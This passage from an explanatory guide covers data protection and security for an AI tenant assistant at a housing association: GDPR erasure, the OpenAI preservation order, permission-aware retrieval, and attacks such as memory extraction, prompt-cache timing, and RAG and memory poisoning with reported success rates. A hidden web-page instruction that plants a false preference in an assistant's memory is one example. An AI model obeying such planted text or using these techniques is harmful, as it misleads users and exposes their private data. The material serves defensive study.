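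The GDPR's accountability principle, in Article 5(2), requires every controller to be able to show that it complies. It sets no minimum retention period and does not require a log of every answer. The record of processing under Article 30 describes kinds of data, purposes and recipients, so it can list "health information that tenants give the assistant" without naming Mara. Logs that contain personal data are subject to the same storage limits as any other personal data.

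### When the association may refuse erasure

Article 17(3) of the GDPR lists five exceptions. Each applies only as far as keeping the data is necessary for the purpose in question.

| Exception | Could it apply to Mara's data? |
|---|---|
| (a) Freedom of expression and information | Hardly, because the public has no interest in her operation |
| (b) A legal obligation under EU or national law, or a public task | Yes, for records that a law requires, such as AI Act logs |
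| (c) Public health | No, because her housing needs do not concern it |
| (d) Archiving in the public interest, research or statistics | Only if erasure would make the work impossible or seriously impair it, and counting requests for ground-floor flats does not require her name |
| (e) Legal claims | Yes, for example if she disputes how the association allocated a flat |

Where the AI Act applies, an operator can't rely on exception (b) to keep full prompts for six months if a log of references would meet the Act's requirements, because the text is then unnecessary. The exceptions also don't let the association keep using the data as before. If it needs Mara's message for a court case, it can keep the message in a locked file and remove it from the assistant's memory.

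### The order to keep deleted ChatGPT conversations

Courts can require an organisation to stop deleting possible evidence, a requirement known as a legal hold. The best-known hold on AI records arose from the copyright case that the New York Times brought against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Other news organisations later joined the case. The plaintiffs wanted users' conversations as evidence that ChatGPT reproduces their articles.

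In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to order OpenAI to keep everything. She asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted, and OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even where a user or a privacy law required deletion. The next day, OpenAI (2025) asked her to reconsider, arguing that the order forced it to break legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people.

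In her refusal, Wang (2025) repeated a hypothetical from January, in which a user who had used ChatGPT to get around the newspaper's paywall might hear about the lawsuit and delete the conversations. The remaining conversations would then understate how often ChatGPT reproduced articles. In June the district judge, Sidney Stein, left the order in place. He called it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete conversations for this reason, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). Neither judge had evidence of how many users did so.

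The order affected people who had no part in the case. LexBlog's *Too Big to Preserve* (2025) says it covered temporary chats and responses sent through the API, the connection that other companies' software uses. Willison (2025) notes that OpenAI had previously kept API outputs for 30 days. OpenAI told customers that the hold applied to its Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to ordinary API customers, but not to Enterprise or Edu customers or to API customers with an agreement that OpenAI would retain nothing. A housing association with an ordinary API account would therefore have had its tenants' prompts held in the United States.

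OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve conversations ended on 26 September 2025, under the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025). OpenAI still had to keep what it had already set aside, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving conversations from accounts linked to a list of websites, some with British and Spanish addresses, wherever the users were. By the time the ongoing duty ended, a European user's deleted chat could have spent more than four months in the segregated store.

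### Twenty million conversations

The parties next disputed who could read the conversations. The news organisations first proposed a sample of 1.4 billion, then asked for 120 million and settled for 20 million. OpenAI wanted to hand over only those connected to the news organisations' articles. OpenAI (2025) cited the other side's estimate that these made up 0.001% to 0.006% of the total, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in the sample. Wang ordered the company to produce all 20 million, with identifying details removed.

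OpenAI objected that removing names, contact details and numbers leaves private content in place, such as an account of someone's finances or immigration status. It also argued that the users were not parties to the case and could not object, that a search for matching text would have been less intrusive, and that Wang had protected the Times's own ChatGPT records from disclosure. Wang accepted that the privacy concerns were sincere but held that the other conversations were also relevant to OpenAI's defence.

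Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026. The privacy safeguards were the reduced sample, the removal of identifying details and a protective order restricting use of the material (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026). OpenAI had relied on a wiretap precedent, but Stein distinguished it because ChatGPT users had given the company their messages voluntarily (National Law Review, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, 2026).

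That reasoning is a better reply to the comparison with wiretaps than to the objection about private content. Mara also told the association about her operation voluntarily, but only to find a suitable flat. With her name removed, her message would still describe the operation, and someone who knew her might recognise it.

OpenAI's first version of the sample, in December 2025, contained more than 19 billion redactions. Wang called the data unusable, and a version with fewer redactions followed in January. In March 2026 she ordered the company to produce another 88 million logs that predate its filter against repeating protected text, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

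Whether OpenAI complied with the hold is now in dispute. In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after the May 2025 order, had to replace over a million of those chosen for the sample, and concealed its ability to search its logs. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the motion relies on an employee's recent testimony. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). In its formal reply in August, it argued that the motion misrepresents events and treats routine practices as violations (Mealey's, *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion*, 2026).

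An operator under a legal hold needs to record which deletion jobs it stopped and when, and to be able to search the data it keeps. OpenAI compresses older conversations, and only details such as the date remain searchable until it decompresses them.

### Deletion receipts and signed proofs

A deletion receipt lists what an operator deleted, from which stores and when. It should identify items by ID, not by their text. Navaie recommends issuing it only after every downstream system has confirmed the deletion, although deletion from backups can follow later. The association could therefore send Mara an interim reply, then a final receipt once the last affected backup has expired.

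A deletion receipt signed by the association gives Mara something to show the authorities if her data turns up later. But the signature doesn't prove that the data was deleted, because the association can sign a false receipt.

A more elaborate proof covers the contents of the store. Each day, the operator sorts the IDs of all its records and combines them in a Merkle tree. The software hashes the IDs, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single value, the root, remains, which the operator publishes. To prove that mem-0412 is gone, the operator shows that mem-0411 and mem-0413 are now neighbours in the list and supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from them. In a store of a million records, this takes about 20 hashes for each neighbour.

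This proves that the published list doesn't contain the ID. The same text could still exist under another ID, in a log, at a supplier or on an engineer's laptop. Special hardware can also certify which deletion program ran, but no proof can rule out a copy that someone made beforehand, because copying leaves no mark on the original.

*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* therefore defines verified forgetting more modestly. For a deleted item X and a test question q drawn from a stated set, the operator has to show that

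Pr(q exposes X) ≤ ε

The operator must choose the limit ε before testing and name the stores, means of access and questions that the claim covers. In a receipt to Mara, the operator can honestly write "We deleted these items from these stores and found no remaining copy in them", but not "No copy exists".

### Choosing how to keep logs

| Method | What an auditor can see | What remains of deleted data | Main weakness |
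|---|---|---|---|
| Short retention | Everything, until the log expires | Nothing after expiry | A complaint may arrive too late, and 30 days is below the AI Act's minimum for high-risk systems |
| Redacted logs | The text without the details removed | Whatever the software missed or was not designed to remove | Heavy redaction can make the log useless |
| Separate keys | Everything, while the key exists | Unreadable data, once every copy of the key is gone | The operator must manage many keys, and a hold has to stop their destruction too |
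| Restricted access | Everything, for a few authorised people | All of it | It deletes nothing, and a court can order disclosure |

Redaction can easily remove too much or too little, as the dispute over the OpenAI sample shows. References avoid this problem because the text never enters the log.

The association could keep its reference log for six months and full prompts for 14 days, encrypted with a separate key for each tenant and accessible to two engineers. That would let the engineers investigate most faults soon after they occur. If Mara asks for erasure, the association can delete her full prompts immediately and check whether it still needs the references.

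### A request that arrives during a hold

Suppose another tenant sues the association, claiming that the assistant hid suitable flats from disabled people. A court has ordered the association to preserve records of answers about vacancies when Mara's erasure request arrives on 1 June. The association should decide in this order:

1. **Pause deletion of anything the hold might cover.** This includes automatic expiry, index rebuilds and key destruction, and suppliers have to pause too. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan (2025), in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise building controls that can pause deletion by user, region or product, so that one lawsuit does not stop it for everyone.
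2. **Read the order and list the items it covers.** An answer about flats and the memories behind it are probably covered, but a note about Mara's leaking tap is not. Delete whatever is outside the order and within her request as usual.
3. **Find the legal ground for keeping the rest.** An order under EU or national law can fall under exception (b), and evidence needed for a claim under (e). An American order alone does not meet (b), although (e) may still apply. For health data, Article 9(2)(f) separately permits processing that is necessary for legal claims. A foreign demand to hand data over also raises Article 48, which limits the enforcement of such orders in the EU.
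4. **Ask for a narrower order if it covers more than the case needs.** The association could offer to keep the answers and item IDs but remove details of the operation. Until the court or the other side agrees in a binding form, it has to keep everything covered.
5. **Move a complete copy to a locked store,** with its versions, dates and lineage. Give it its own key, and restrict access to the people handling the case.
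6. **Remove the working copies.** Once a lawyer has confirmed that the locked copy satisfies the order, delete the items from the index, agent memory and caches. The assistant must not be able to retrieve the locked copy.
7. **Reply to Mara by 1 July.** Tell her what the association has deleted, what it has kept and why, and when it will review the decision. The reply must also mention her right to complain to the data protection authority or go to court.
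8. **Delete the locked copy when the hold ends.** Set a regular date for checking whether it has ended, and confirm that no other exception applies. Then delete the copy and its backups, destroy the key and send Mara the final receipt without waiting for her to ask again.

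## Controlling who can retrieve what, including from caches

The association can keep a locked court file out of the assistant's index, but most stored text has to be searchable for some people and hidden from others. For example, the lettings team needs to know that Mara wants a ground-floor flat, but the gardening contractor doesn't, and the tenant next door must not be able to find out by asking the assistant.

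### How an index gets around a locked folder

Suppose the file on Mara's dispute with her neighbour is in a folder that only two managers can open. The indexing software runs under its own account, which can read every folder, and it copies the file's text into the index. When a repairs employee asks about problems in Mara's building, the assistant may retrieve a chunk about the dispute and include details from it in the answer, even though the employee doesn't have permission to open the file.

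Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, describe this as a gap between relevance and authorisation. For a user u and a question q, a safe search returns only documents d that meet two conditions:

relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit

Here θ is the minimum relevance and P is the permission policy. An ordinary vector search tests only relevance. The Datenschutzkonferenz recommends roles and departmental separation, which are ways to add the permission test.

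Arceo and Narsing put documents from three invented departments into a shared system and ran 300 searches for another department's material. Without permission checks, 98% to 100% of the searches returned some of it, but with checks, none did. The test made leaks more likely than everyday use would, because the departments' topics overlapped and every search aimed at forbidden text. Arceo and Narsing also sent 90 prompts designed to make the system ignore its rules. Without checks, 62% to 80% of these retrieved another department's text. With checks, none did, so the model had no forbidden text to reveal.

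### Where to check permissions

Filtering after the search is the easiest method to add, but its failures are easy to miss. Suppose a repairs employee asks which buildings had damp last winter, and the search fetches the ten closest chunks. The software removes eight because they come from complaint files that the employee may not open. The remaining two are both about Mill Lane, so the model replies that Mill Lane had damp. Reports about damp in five other buildings, all open to the employee, ranked 11th or lower, so the search never fetched them. The answer reveals nothing confidential, but it omits those five buildings without indicating that anything is missing.

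If a reader may open a share p of the relevant chunks, fetching n of them leaves about np after the permission check. When p is 20%, fetching ten chunks leaves two on average. To keep ten, the software would have to fetch about 50 when p is 20% and about 1,000 when p is 1%. Arceo and Narsing measured the effect with software that fetched five times as many results as it needed. The share of the five correct results it found fell from 100% in a store of 100 chunks to 10% with 1,000 chunks and 0.2% with 50,000.

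The forbidden text has also left the database by the time the filter checks it. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 118 defences and cites a test in which this happened in 86.1% of basic queries. A bug in the filter can then let the text through to the model. When *Beyond Similarity Search* (2026) simulated such bugs, two of 1,000 queries leaked forbidden text, but none did when the database itself enforced the permissions. The 0.2% rate depends on the simulated bugs, so it is not an estimate for real systems.

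Filtering inside the search avoids both problems if the database supports it well. Each chunk has a label listing who may read it, and the search returns only permitted chunks. But an HNSW search that skips forbidden embeddings may fail to reach some permitted ones. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) describes ACORN, which addresses this by giving each embedding more links so that the permitted ones stay connected. A policy change can also require rewriting the labels on every affected chunk.

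If each group has its own index, a search can reach another group's documents only if the software opens the wrong index. (Engineers call these groups "tenants", which here doesn't mean renters.) But if 12 teams need the lettings policy, the association has to store 12 copies and make every correction or deletion 12 times. A single filtered index takes less storage and upkeep when most readers are allowed to open most of the collection.

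| Method | Main failure | Reasonable use |
|---|---|---|
| Filter after the search | Too few results, and forbidden text leaves the database | A second check behind another method |
| Filter inside the search | Wrong or outdated labels, and missed results in some databases | Most documents and each tenant's memories |
| Separate indexes | Duplicate copies, and requests sent to the wrong index | Highly sensitive files, such as legal disputes |

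*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* combines all three in its example of an insurance company, and the same combination would suit the association. Having a model decide who gets access is a poor substitute. Liu and colleagues cite a model that scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure of correct decisions, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94.

Some researchers instead keep one index and apply a different geometric transformation to each group's embeddings, so that one group's queries no longer match another's chunks. Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026), in *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, found that this separates the groups well but does not keep the content confidential, prevent forged queries or hide which access policy applies to a record.

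### Every route to the store needs the check

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service from the company where three of them work. Four groups of six agents shared one customer account, and one agent in each group stored two secrets. Agents then searched for secrets they were not entitled to see. Each search specified the agent's own group as a filter, but 72 of 164 searches still returned the secrets. The filter was the only barrier because the searches used a key that could read the whole account.

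The researchers also gave agents restricted keys and found a different gap. An agent that knew a record's ID could fetch the record from another group, because the fetch function checked only the customer account. The company fixed this the next day, and all 36 repeat attempts failed. An operator that tests only its chat window would miss such a gap.

Memories that several people can reach need their own access rule. *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) defines a memory's audience as the people who were present when the system recorded it. The memory enters a later conversation only if everyone present belongs to that audience. If Mara shares her tenancy with a partner, what she told the assistant when she was alone with it would stay out of their joint chats. Only people who may read everything behind a summary should be able to retrieve it.

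### When someone loses access

Suppose an employee moves from lettings to repairs at 9 a.m. on Monday. The file server immediately blocks her access to the lettings files, but the index has its own copy of the permissions, which updates at 2 a.m. each night. For 17 hours, the assistant can still show her files that she can no longer open. If the update fails, she keeps this access until someone notices.

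At five questions an hour, she could make 85 searches in that time, while an agent that searches once a second could make 61,200. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) therefore proposes limiting the number of operations between permission checks, as well as the time. With a limit of 50, a fast agent could make at most 50 searches on outdated permissions.

The association could store the name of a permitted team on each chunk and look up the team's current members at every search. The employee's move would then take effect immediately, but a change to the folder's own permissions would not. To cover that too, the software can check permissions on the file server for the few chunks it is about to give the model, and withhold them if the server doesn't respond. This adds a short delay to each question and does not remove lettings information that the assistant has already saved in her chats or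 memory, which needs a separate check.

A label also has no effect if the search ignores it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five memory systems an outdated policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both and always ranked the outdated policy higher, and agents then took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials. The study tested outdated records rather than readers who had lost access, but software that ignores one kind of label may well ignore another.

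### Extracting a store with ordinary queries

An outsider who can only chat with an assistant may be able to copy much of its store. *Unveiling Privacy Risks in LLM Agent Memory* (2025) introduced MEXTRA, an attack tested on two agents, one for health records and one for online shopping. Each agent had 200 earlier user requests in memory and added the three or four most similar to the new request to its prompt as examples. Instead of giving the agent a normal task, the attacker asks for those examples in a form that fits the agent's usual output.

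With 30 prompts, the attack recovered 50 of the 55 different requests its searches retrieved from the health agent's memory and 26 of the 27 from the shopping agent's, so the agents revealed nearly everything that reached their prompts. They generally leaked more when they had larger memories or retrieved more examples. All users shared one memory, and the researchers expect that separating it by user would limit the damage. In tests cited by *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, splitting the store, filtering by owner and checking the owner of each result could each stop one user's memories from reaching another user.

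Separation does not protect Mara from a hostile tool that her own assistant uses. *Isolated but Exposed* (2026) presents SPORE, an attack in which an outside tool extracts memories from the agent that calls it. Checking the reader's identity does not stop the attack, because the agent is allowed to read those memories. The remedy is to limit what the assistant may send to each tool, as with the emails discussed earlier.

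Document stores are also exposed. *SNAPRAG* (2026) attacked five RAG systems protected by Llama Guard 3, a model that screens questions and answers. On one system the guard blocked 40.8% of the 2,000 queries, but the attack still recovered about half of the knowledge base.

| Attack | Effort | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| MEXTRA, health agent | 30 prompts | 25% of stored requests |
| MEXTRA, shopping agent | 30 prompts | 13% of stored requests |
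| SPORE | 20 user requests that triggered the tool | 47.0% of records |
| SPORE | Unlimited triggers | Up to 80.0% of records |
| SNAPRAG, most heavily blocked system | 2,000 queries | 50.7% of the knowledge base |

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) describes four common defences. An operator can reject suspicious questions, discard weakly matching chunks, instruct the model not to reveal private text, or have it summarise instead of quoting. Attackers can respond by writing questions that resemble ordinary ones. Discarding weak matches can also make answers worse. In one study cited by Liu and colleagues, it cut the answer-quality score from 0.39 to 0.13.

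Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes any run of eight words or word parts copied from a protected source. The filter stopped all long verbatim copying, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting to each reply, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts. Of the 118 defences the team surveyed, 92% reportedly improved protection, but only 11 studies let the attacker adapt over several queries. An operator should therefore rely mainly on keeping protected text out of the prompt, and limit how many different chunks one account can retrieve in a day.

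### Finding out whether a document is in the store

In membership inference, an attacker tries to find out whether a particular document or memory is in the store. The answer can be harmful even if the attacker already has the text. If a neighbour has a copy of an eviction warning addressed to Mara, learning that it is in the association's index would confirm that the association sent it.

The memory security survey describes an attack, MRM-MIA, that tests whether a chat agent has stored a particular memory by prompting it several times to recall that memory and combining the results. The attack can work from the replies alone, or use the model's word probabilities or a record of the search if these are available. An assistant can also reveal that the store holds matching records through a helpful message such as "Eight results are hidden from you".

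One defence cited by Liu and colleagues groups similar items with some randomness when it builds the store. It lowered an attack's accuracy from 70.22% to 53.60%, while accuracy on the system's normal task fell by 2.6%. If half of the candidates are in the store, guessing would be right 50% of the time, so little of the attack's advantage remained. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also lists Mirabel and Ensemble Privacy Defense, which suppress the signals such attacks use. Permission checks are still needed with all of these methods, because a document that a user's searches cannot reach has no direct effect on that user's answers.

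### One tenant's answer for another

An answer cache skips the search and any permission check inside it. Suppose Mara, a tenant, asks "When is my repair visit?" and the assistant replies, "Thursday at 3, after your hospital appointment." If another tenant asks the same question, a cache shared by all tenants would send them Mara's answer. Raising the similarity threshold cannot prevent this, because the two questions have identical embeddings and a similarity of 1.

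The cache has to check the reader as well as the question. It should return an answer to user u only if

cos(E(k), E(q)) ≥ τ and u ∈ readers(d₁) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₘ)

where d₁ to dₘ are all the items in the prompt that produced the answer, including the original question and chat. Mara's repair record has only her and some employees as readers, so the other tenant gets a new answer. The software must also delete the cached answer when one of those items changes, or recheck its readers at each use. A simpler rule is to share only answers to general questions that the model wrote entirely from public documents, and to keep all others within one user's session.

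### What response times can reveal

A prompt cache makes a response start sooner if the provider has recently processed the same opening. It never returns another user's text, but if customers share the cache, someone can test a guess at the opening of another person's prompt by sending it and timing the response. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) sent prompts from one account, repeated them from another, and compared the response times with those for new prompts. Of the 17 providers they tested, seven, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. Several changed their systems after the researchers told them.

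The attack lets someone confirm guesses, and many caches store only the long openings of prompts, so a short secret inside a long prompt is hard to find. Software that matches smaller pieces of a prompt is riskier. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker could rebuild prompts piece by piece on a shared server by observing which guesses the server handled first.

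OpenAI now states that it does not share caches between organisations, and since February 2026 Anthropic has separated them by workspace, a division within a customer's account. Neither limit automatically separates Mara from her neighbour, because both their prompts arrive through the association's account. An association that runs its own model can add a different secret value to each tenant's cache keys, which the open-source server vLLM supports. Each tenant's requests can then reuse only that tenant's cache entries, so the association saves less computing.

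### Private repositories that Copilot could still read

In 2025 the security company Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could return the contents of one of the company's private repositories on GitHub, a site for storing program code. Lasso had accidentally made the repository public for a short time, and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had cached a copy. After Lasso made the repository private again, GitHub showed outsiders an error page, but Copilot could still return the contents from Bing's copy.

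Lasso then looked for repositories that had been public at some point in 2024 but that their owners had since deleted or made private. It found more than 20,000, belonging to more than 16,000 organisations, whose data was still available through Copilot. Microsoft rated the problem as low severity. It removed public links to Bing's cached pages in December 2024, but according to Lasso, Copilot could still read the copies.

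These repositories had all been public, so other people may have copied them too. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated a similar problem inside an organisation, where Copilot for Microsoft 365 could reveal text from a deleted document through a cached copy.

### Checks an operator can run

1. Plant a different invented fact in each restricted folder and each test tenant's memory. Search for all of them from every type of account, through the chat, the search function, fetching by ID and any connected tool. Any fact that reaches the wrong account is a failure.
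2. Make the same searches from accounts that should have access. If the facts don't appear, the filter is blocking permitted text or the search is missing it.
3. Log how many results the search fetched and how many remained after the permission check. If too few remain, have the software search again or tell the user that the answer may be incomplete, without mentioning hidden documents.
4. Remove a test employee's access at the source and repeat a question until the assistant stops using the file. Record the delay. Compare the result with an employee who keeps access and one who loses and regains it.
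5. Ask the same personal question from two test tenants' accounts, with the answer cache on. Then change a source document and ask again.
6. Send the same long, invented opening from two test tenants' accounts and compare the response times with those for new openings. Repeat this several hundred times, because network delays vary.
7. Make a test document private, delete another, and ask about both immediately, after an hour and after the next index update.
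8. Count the different chunks that each account retrieves in a day, and investigate accounts that work steadily through the store.
9. If a check reveals a real tenant's data to the wrong person, stop that route and treat the leak as a possible data breach.

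## How false or hostile entries enter a store and what they do

Permission checks control who may read a text, but they do not test whether it is true. Suppose a plumbing company sends the housing association a leaflet for tenants, and an employee adds it to the document index. The leaflet lists the company's premium-rate number as the association's emergency line. When Mara asks the assistant whom to call about a burst pipe at night, it may give her that number. A permission check would not prevent this, because all tenants may read the leaflet.

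Security researchers use "poisoning" to mean placing false or hostile entries in a store to change later answers or actions. To plant a document, an attacker only has to get it into the index, where it can mislead everyone who asks the question it targets. A planted memory usually misleads one user, and the attacker first has to get the model to write it.

### Two conditions for a planted passage

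Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out two conditions that a planted passage P must meet. If Q is the question the attacker targets and R is the answer the attacker wants, they are:

1. Retrieval: P is among the k passages that the search returns for Q.
2. Generation: the model answers R when it receives Q with P as its only source.

The leaflet meets the first condition if its embedding is closer to the embedding of Mara's question than nearly all the other chunks' embeddings are. It meets the second condition if the model repeats the number.

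To test the attack, the researchers took 100 factual questions and chose a wrong answer to each. They planted five passages per question in a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia passages. Their attacker could not read the store, send questions to the model or find out which retriever the system used. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both gave the chosen wrong answer to 97% of the questions. Without the attack, PaLM 2 had answered 70% correctly. The scoring software counted any reply that contained the wrong answer, which slightly overstated the attack's success. When the researchers read GPT-4's replies, they found a rate of 92%.

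Meeting only one condition was not enough. The model gave the chosen wrong answer to 3% of the questions when the search always found the passages but they made no false claim, and to 2% when the passages could steer the model but the search never found them. These figures are also a rough base rate for how often the model gave that answer by chance.

The size of the store hardly matters when an attacker plants five passages among 2.7 million, because the model reads only what the search returns. The system retrieved five passages for each question, and on average 96% of them were planted, so the model received almost nothing that contradicted the attacker. When the system retrieved more than five, the results included more genuine passages and the attack succeeded less often.

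### Results in more realistic systems

An important fact often appears several times in a real collection, and many systems check their search results before using them. Three later studies ran PoisonedRAG in a simple system and then in a more realistic one, using Natural Questions, a standard set of questions people typed into Google.

In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) expanded the collection with more passages that contained the correct answers. In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added a reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each passage the search found and keeps the best few. In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) split the documents into chunks and also added a reranker.

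| Study | Success in the simple system | Change | Success after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xin and colleagues | 62% | More passages with the correct answer | 11% |
| Yang and colleagues | 72.6% | Reranker trained on clean documents | 34.8% |
| Nie and colleagues | 88.2% | Chunking and a reranker | 13.3% |

The starting rates are not comparable because the teams used different models and scoring. Yang and colleagues' row comes from Llama 3 8B, a small open model, and Nie and colleagues' row comes from GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max did about as well as GPT-4o in the realistic system, at 12%, so the better search probably explains more of the fall than the choice of model.

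A reranker tends to give a low score to text that matches the question but is incoherent. Chunking can also split a planted document so that no single chunk meets both conditions. *Confundo* (2026) likewise reports that earlier attacks work only when a system does not preprocess its documents, for example because the documents are short. A system might well index a one-page leaflet whole.

Retrieving more passages does not reliably protect a system by itself. In the original collection, Zhang, Xin and colleagues found that most attacks stayed effective however many passages the system retrieved. In the collection with extra correct passages, retrieving more brought in more planted text but did not make the attacks more successful. Protection seems to depend on whether the store holds enough correct text. If the association prints its emergency number in a dozen documents but its rule on keeping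 a dog in only one, the rule on dogs would be easier to falsify. In the same benchmark, the attacks were less effective in conversations with several turns and in systems that do not search for every question.

Attackers can adapt to these defences. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which limits the attacker to one planted passage per question. One version still succeeded for 50% of questions in the enlarged collection, although the reranker that Yang and colleagues tested cut its success from 85.0% to 27.2%. Both teams that studied rerankers then designed attacks that account for them. Yang and colleagues' attack works with a single planted document, and Nie and colleagues' attack succeeded more than 88% of the time with every model and set of questions in their main test. The main form of Nie and colleagues' attack assumes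 that the attacker can practise on a reranker of the same type as the target's, which is easy if the operator uses a popular open one.

The low figures in the table therefore measure a 2024 attack that was not designed for such systems. They are not a safe estimate of what a determined attacker could do now.

*Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tested newer models, but on only 15 attack scenarios. The attack succeeded in seven with GPT-5.3, nine with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 14 with Llama 4. The difference between GPT-5.3 and Claude could easily be chance. These counts include mild cases. Claude often mentioned the planted content without passing on its harmful instructions, and it violated safety rules in only one scenario. In a separate test, a search found none of three passages written for a different collection, but it found all three after the researchers adapted them to the collection being searched.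 An attacker therefore benefits from knowing roughly what a store contains, and could learn this about a housing association's store because the association publishes most of its policies.

### From an outside text to a saved memory

Suppose Mara is about to move and asks an AI assistant to summarise a removal company's web page. The page contains text meant for the assistant, which causes the assistant to save the note "Mara prefers this company". A month later, when she asks for help arranging the move, the software retrieves the note and the assistant recommends the company without comparing prices. The web page is no longer in the prompt, so neither Mara nor the model can see where the preference came from.

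Jarin and colleagues found that assistants sometimes save details from a pasted text that the user only wanted summarised. An attacker exploits the same weakness deliberately. Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, which must be in the prompt each time it works, a planted memory only has to be written successfully once. It can also do more than bias a recommendation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes an attack in which a retrieved memory overrode the user's explicit instructions and determined which programs the agent called.

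The attack has to succeed at each stage:

P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | retrieved)

If each stage works 80% of the time, the whole attack works about 51% of the time. The survey warns against mistaking the success rate of a later stage for that of the whole attack, an easy mistake because papers tend to put their highest figures in their abstracts.

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, distinguish four ways in which outside text can become a memory:

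1. The text tells the agent to save something, and the agent does so.
2. The agent has a standing instruction to save useful information, and the model judges the text to be useful.
3. The prompt gets too long or the session ends, and the model condenses everything in it, including the outside text, into a summary.
4. The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, which includes a step the attacker added.

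Only the first way depends on a command to save. In the second, the text can just be a false statement that looks like any other fact. Mara's weekly summary is an example of the third. It could include a claim from an email she had asked about in passing.

A memory can also become false without an attacker. The survey describes a test in which stored notes sometimes stated users' claims more confidently than the users had. For example, if Mara says she might manage stairs by June, a careless summary could leave out the "might". The agents in the test relied on the claims less after the researchers edited the notes.

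### Attackers who can only chat

Some attacks, such as AgentPoison (2024), assume that the attacker can write to the store directly. AgentPoison succeeded more than 80% of the time with fewer than 0.1% of the entries poisoned. MINJA (2025) showed that an attacker can do without direct access by sending messages that lead the agent to save hostile records itself. The agent later retrieves those records when it handles other requests.

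These assumptions are weaker than AgentPoison's but still demanding. The attacker needs an account, the agent has to save records of its conversations, and users have to share one memory for those records to mislead anyone else. If the association keeps each tenant's memory separate, a hostile tenant can poison only their own.

Later researchers therefore regard MINJA as a poor model of an attack by an outsider. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) point out that MINJA takes several turns of conversation, which an attacker who only wrote a document does not have. Dash, Ge and colleagues exclude attackers who act as users and memories shared by several users, because both give the attacker more power than an outsider normally has.

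MINJA's conditions are thus idealised for a personal assistant. They may also be idealised for a shared memory that already holds many genuine records, because planted records would have to compete with them in the search, as planted passages do in a document index. The attack is more plausible against an assistant that a whole lettings team uses, or one that stores examples from all its users to handle later requests better.

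### Fabricated memories in six models

Pulipaka and colleagues studied an attack they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document makes an assistant save a false memory about the user that stays dormant until a later conversation. The attacker controls the document but cannot see the memory or take part in the later conversation. The researchers combined documents such as news articles, legal filings and code with false memories. Of these memories, 500 were about the user's preferences, beliefs and similar matters, and 200 were meant to change an agent's actions.

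The table gives the results for the 200 memories about actions when the model decided what to save. The researchers tested retrieval and use separately on a sample of the memories, with a new question on a related topic.

| Model | Written | Retrieved once written | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
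| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The paper's best-known figure, that planted memories caused the intended actions in 60% to 89% of tests, comes from the last column, which counts only memories that the system had retrieved. The abstract of *Hidden in Memory* on the website of the machine learning conference ICML instead gives this range as a share of successful injections, which are all the planted memories that the system had written. The difference is small for related questions, because the system retrieved nearly every planted memory for them, but it would be large for other questions.

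Claude Sonnet 4.6's low rate in the first column brings the product of its three rates down to about 3.7% (0.065 × 0.94 × 0.60). The paper's end-to-end rates for actions on related topics range from 3.0% to 66.0% across models. GPT-5.4's product is 79%, which is above that range, so multiplying rates from separate tests gives only a rough estimate.

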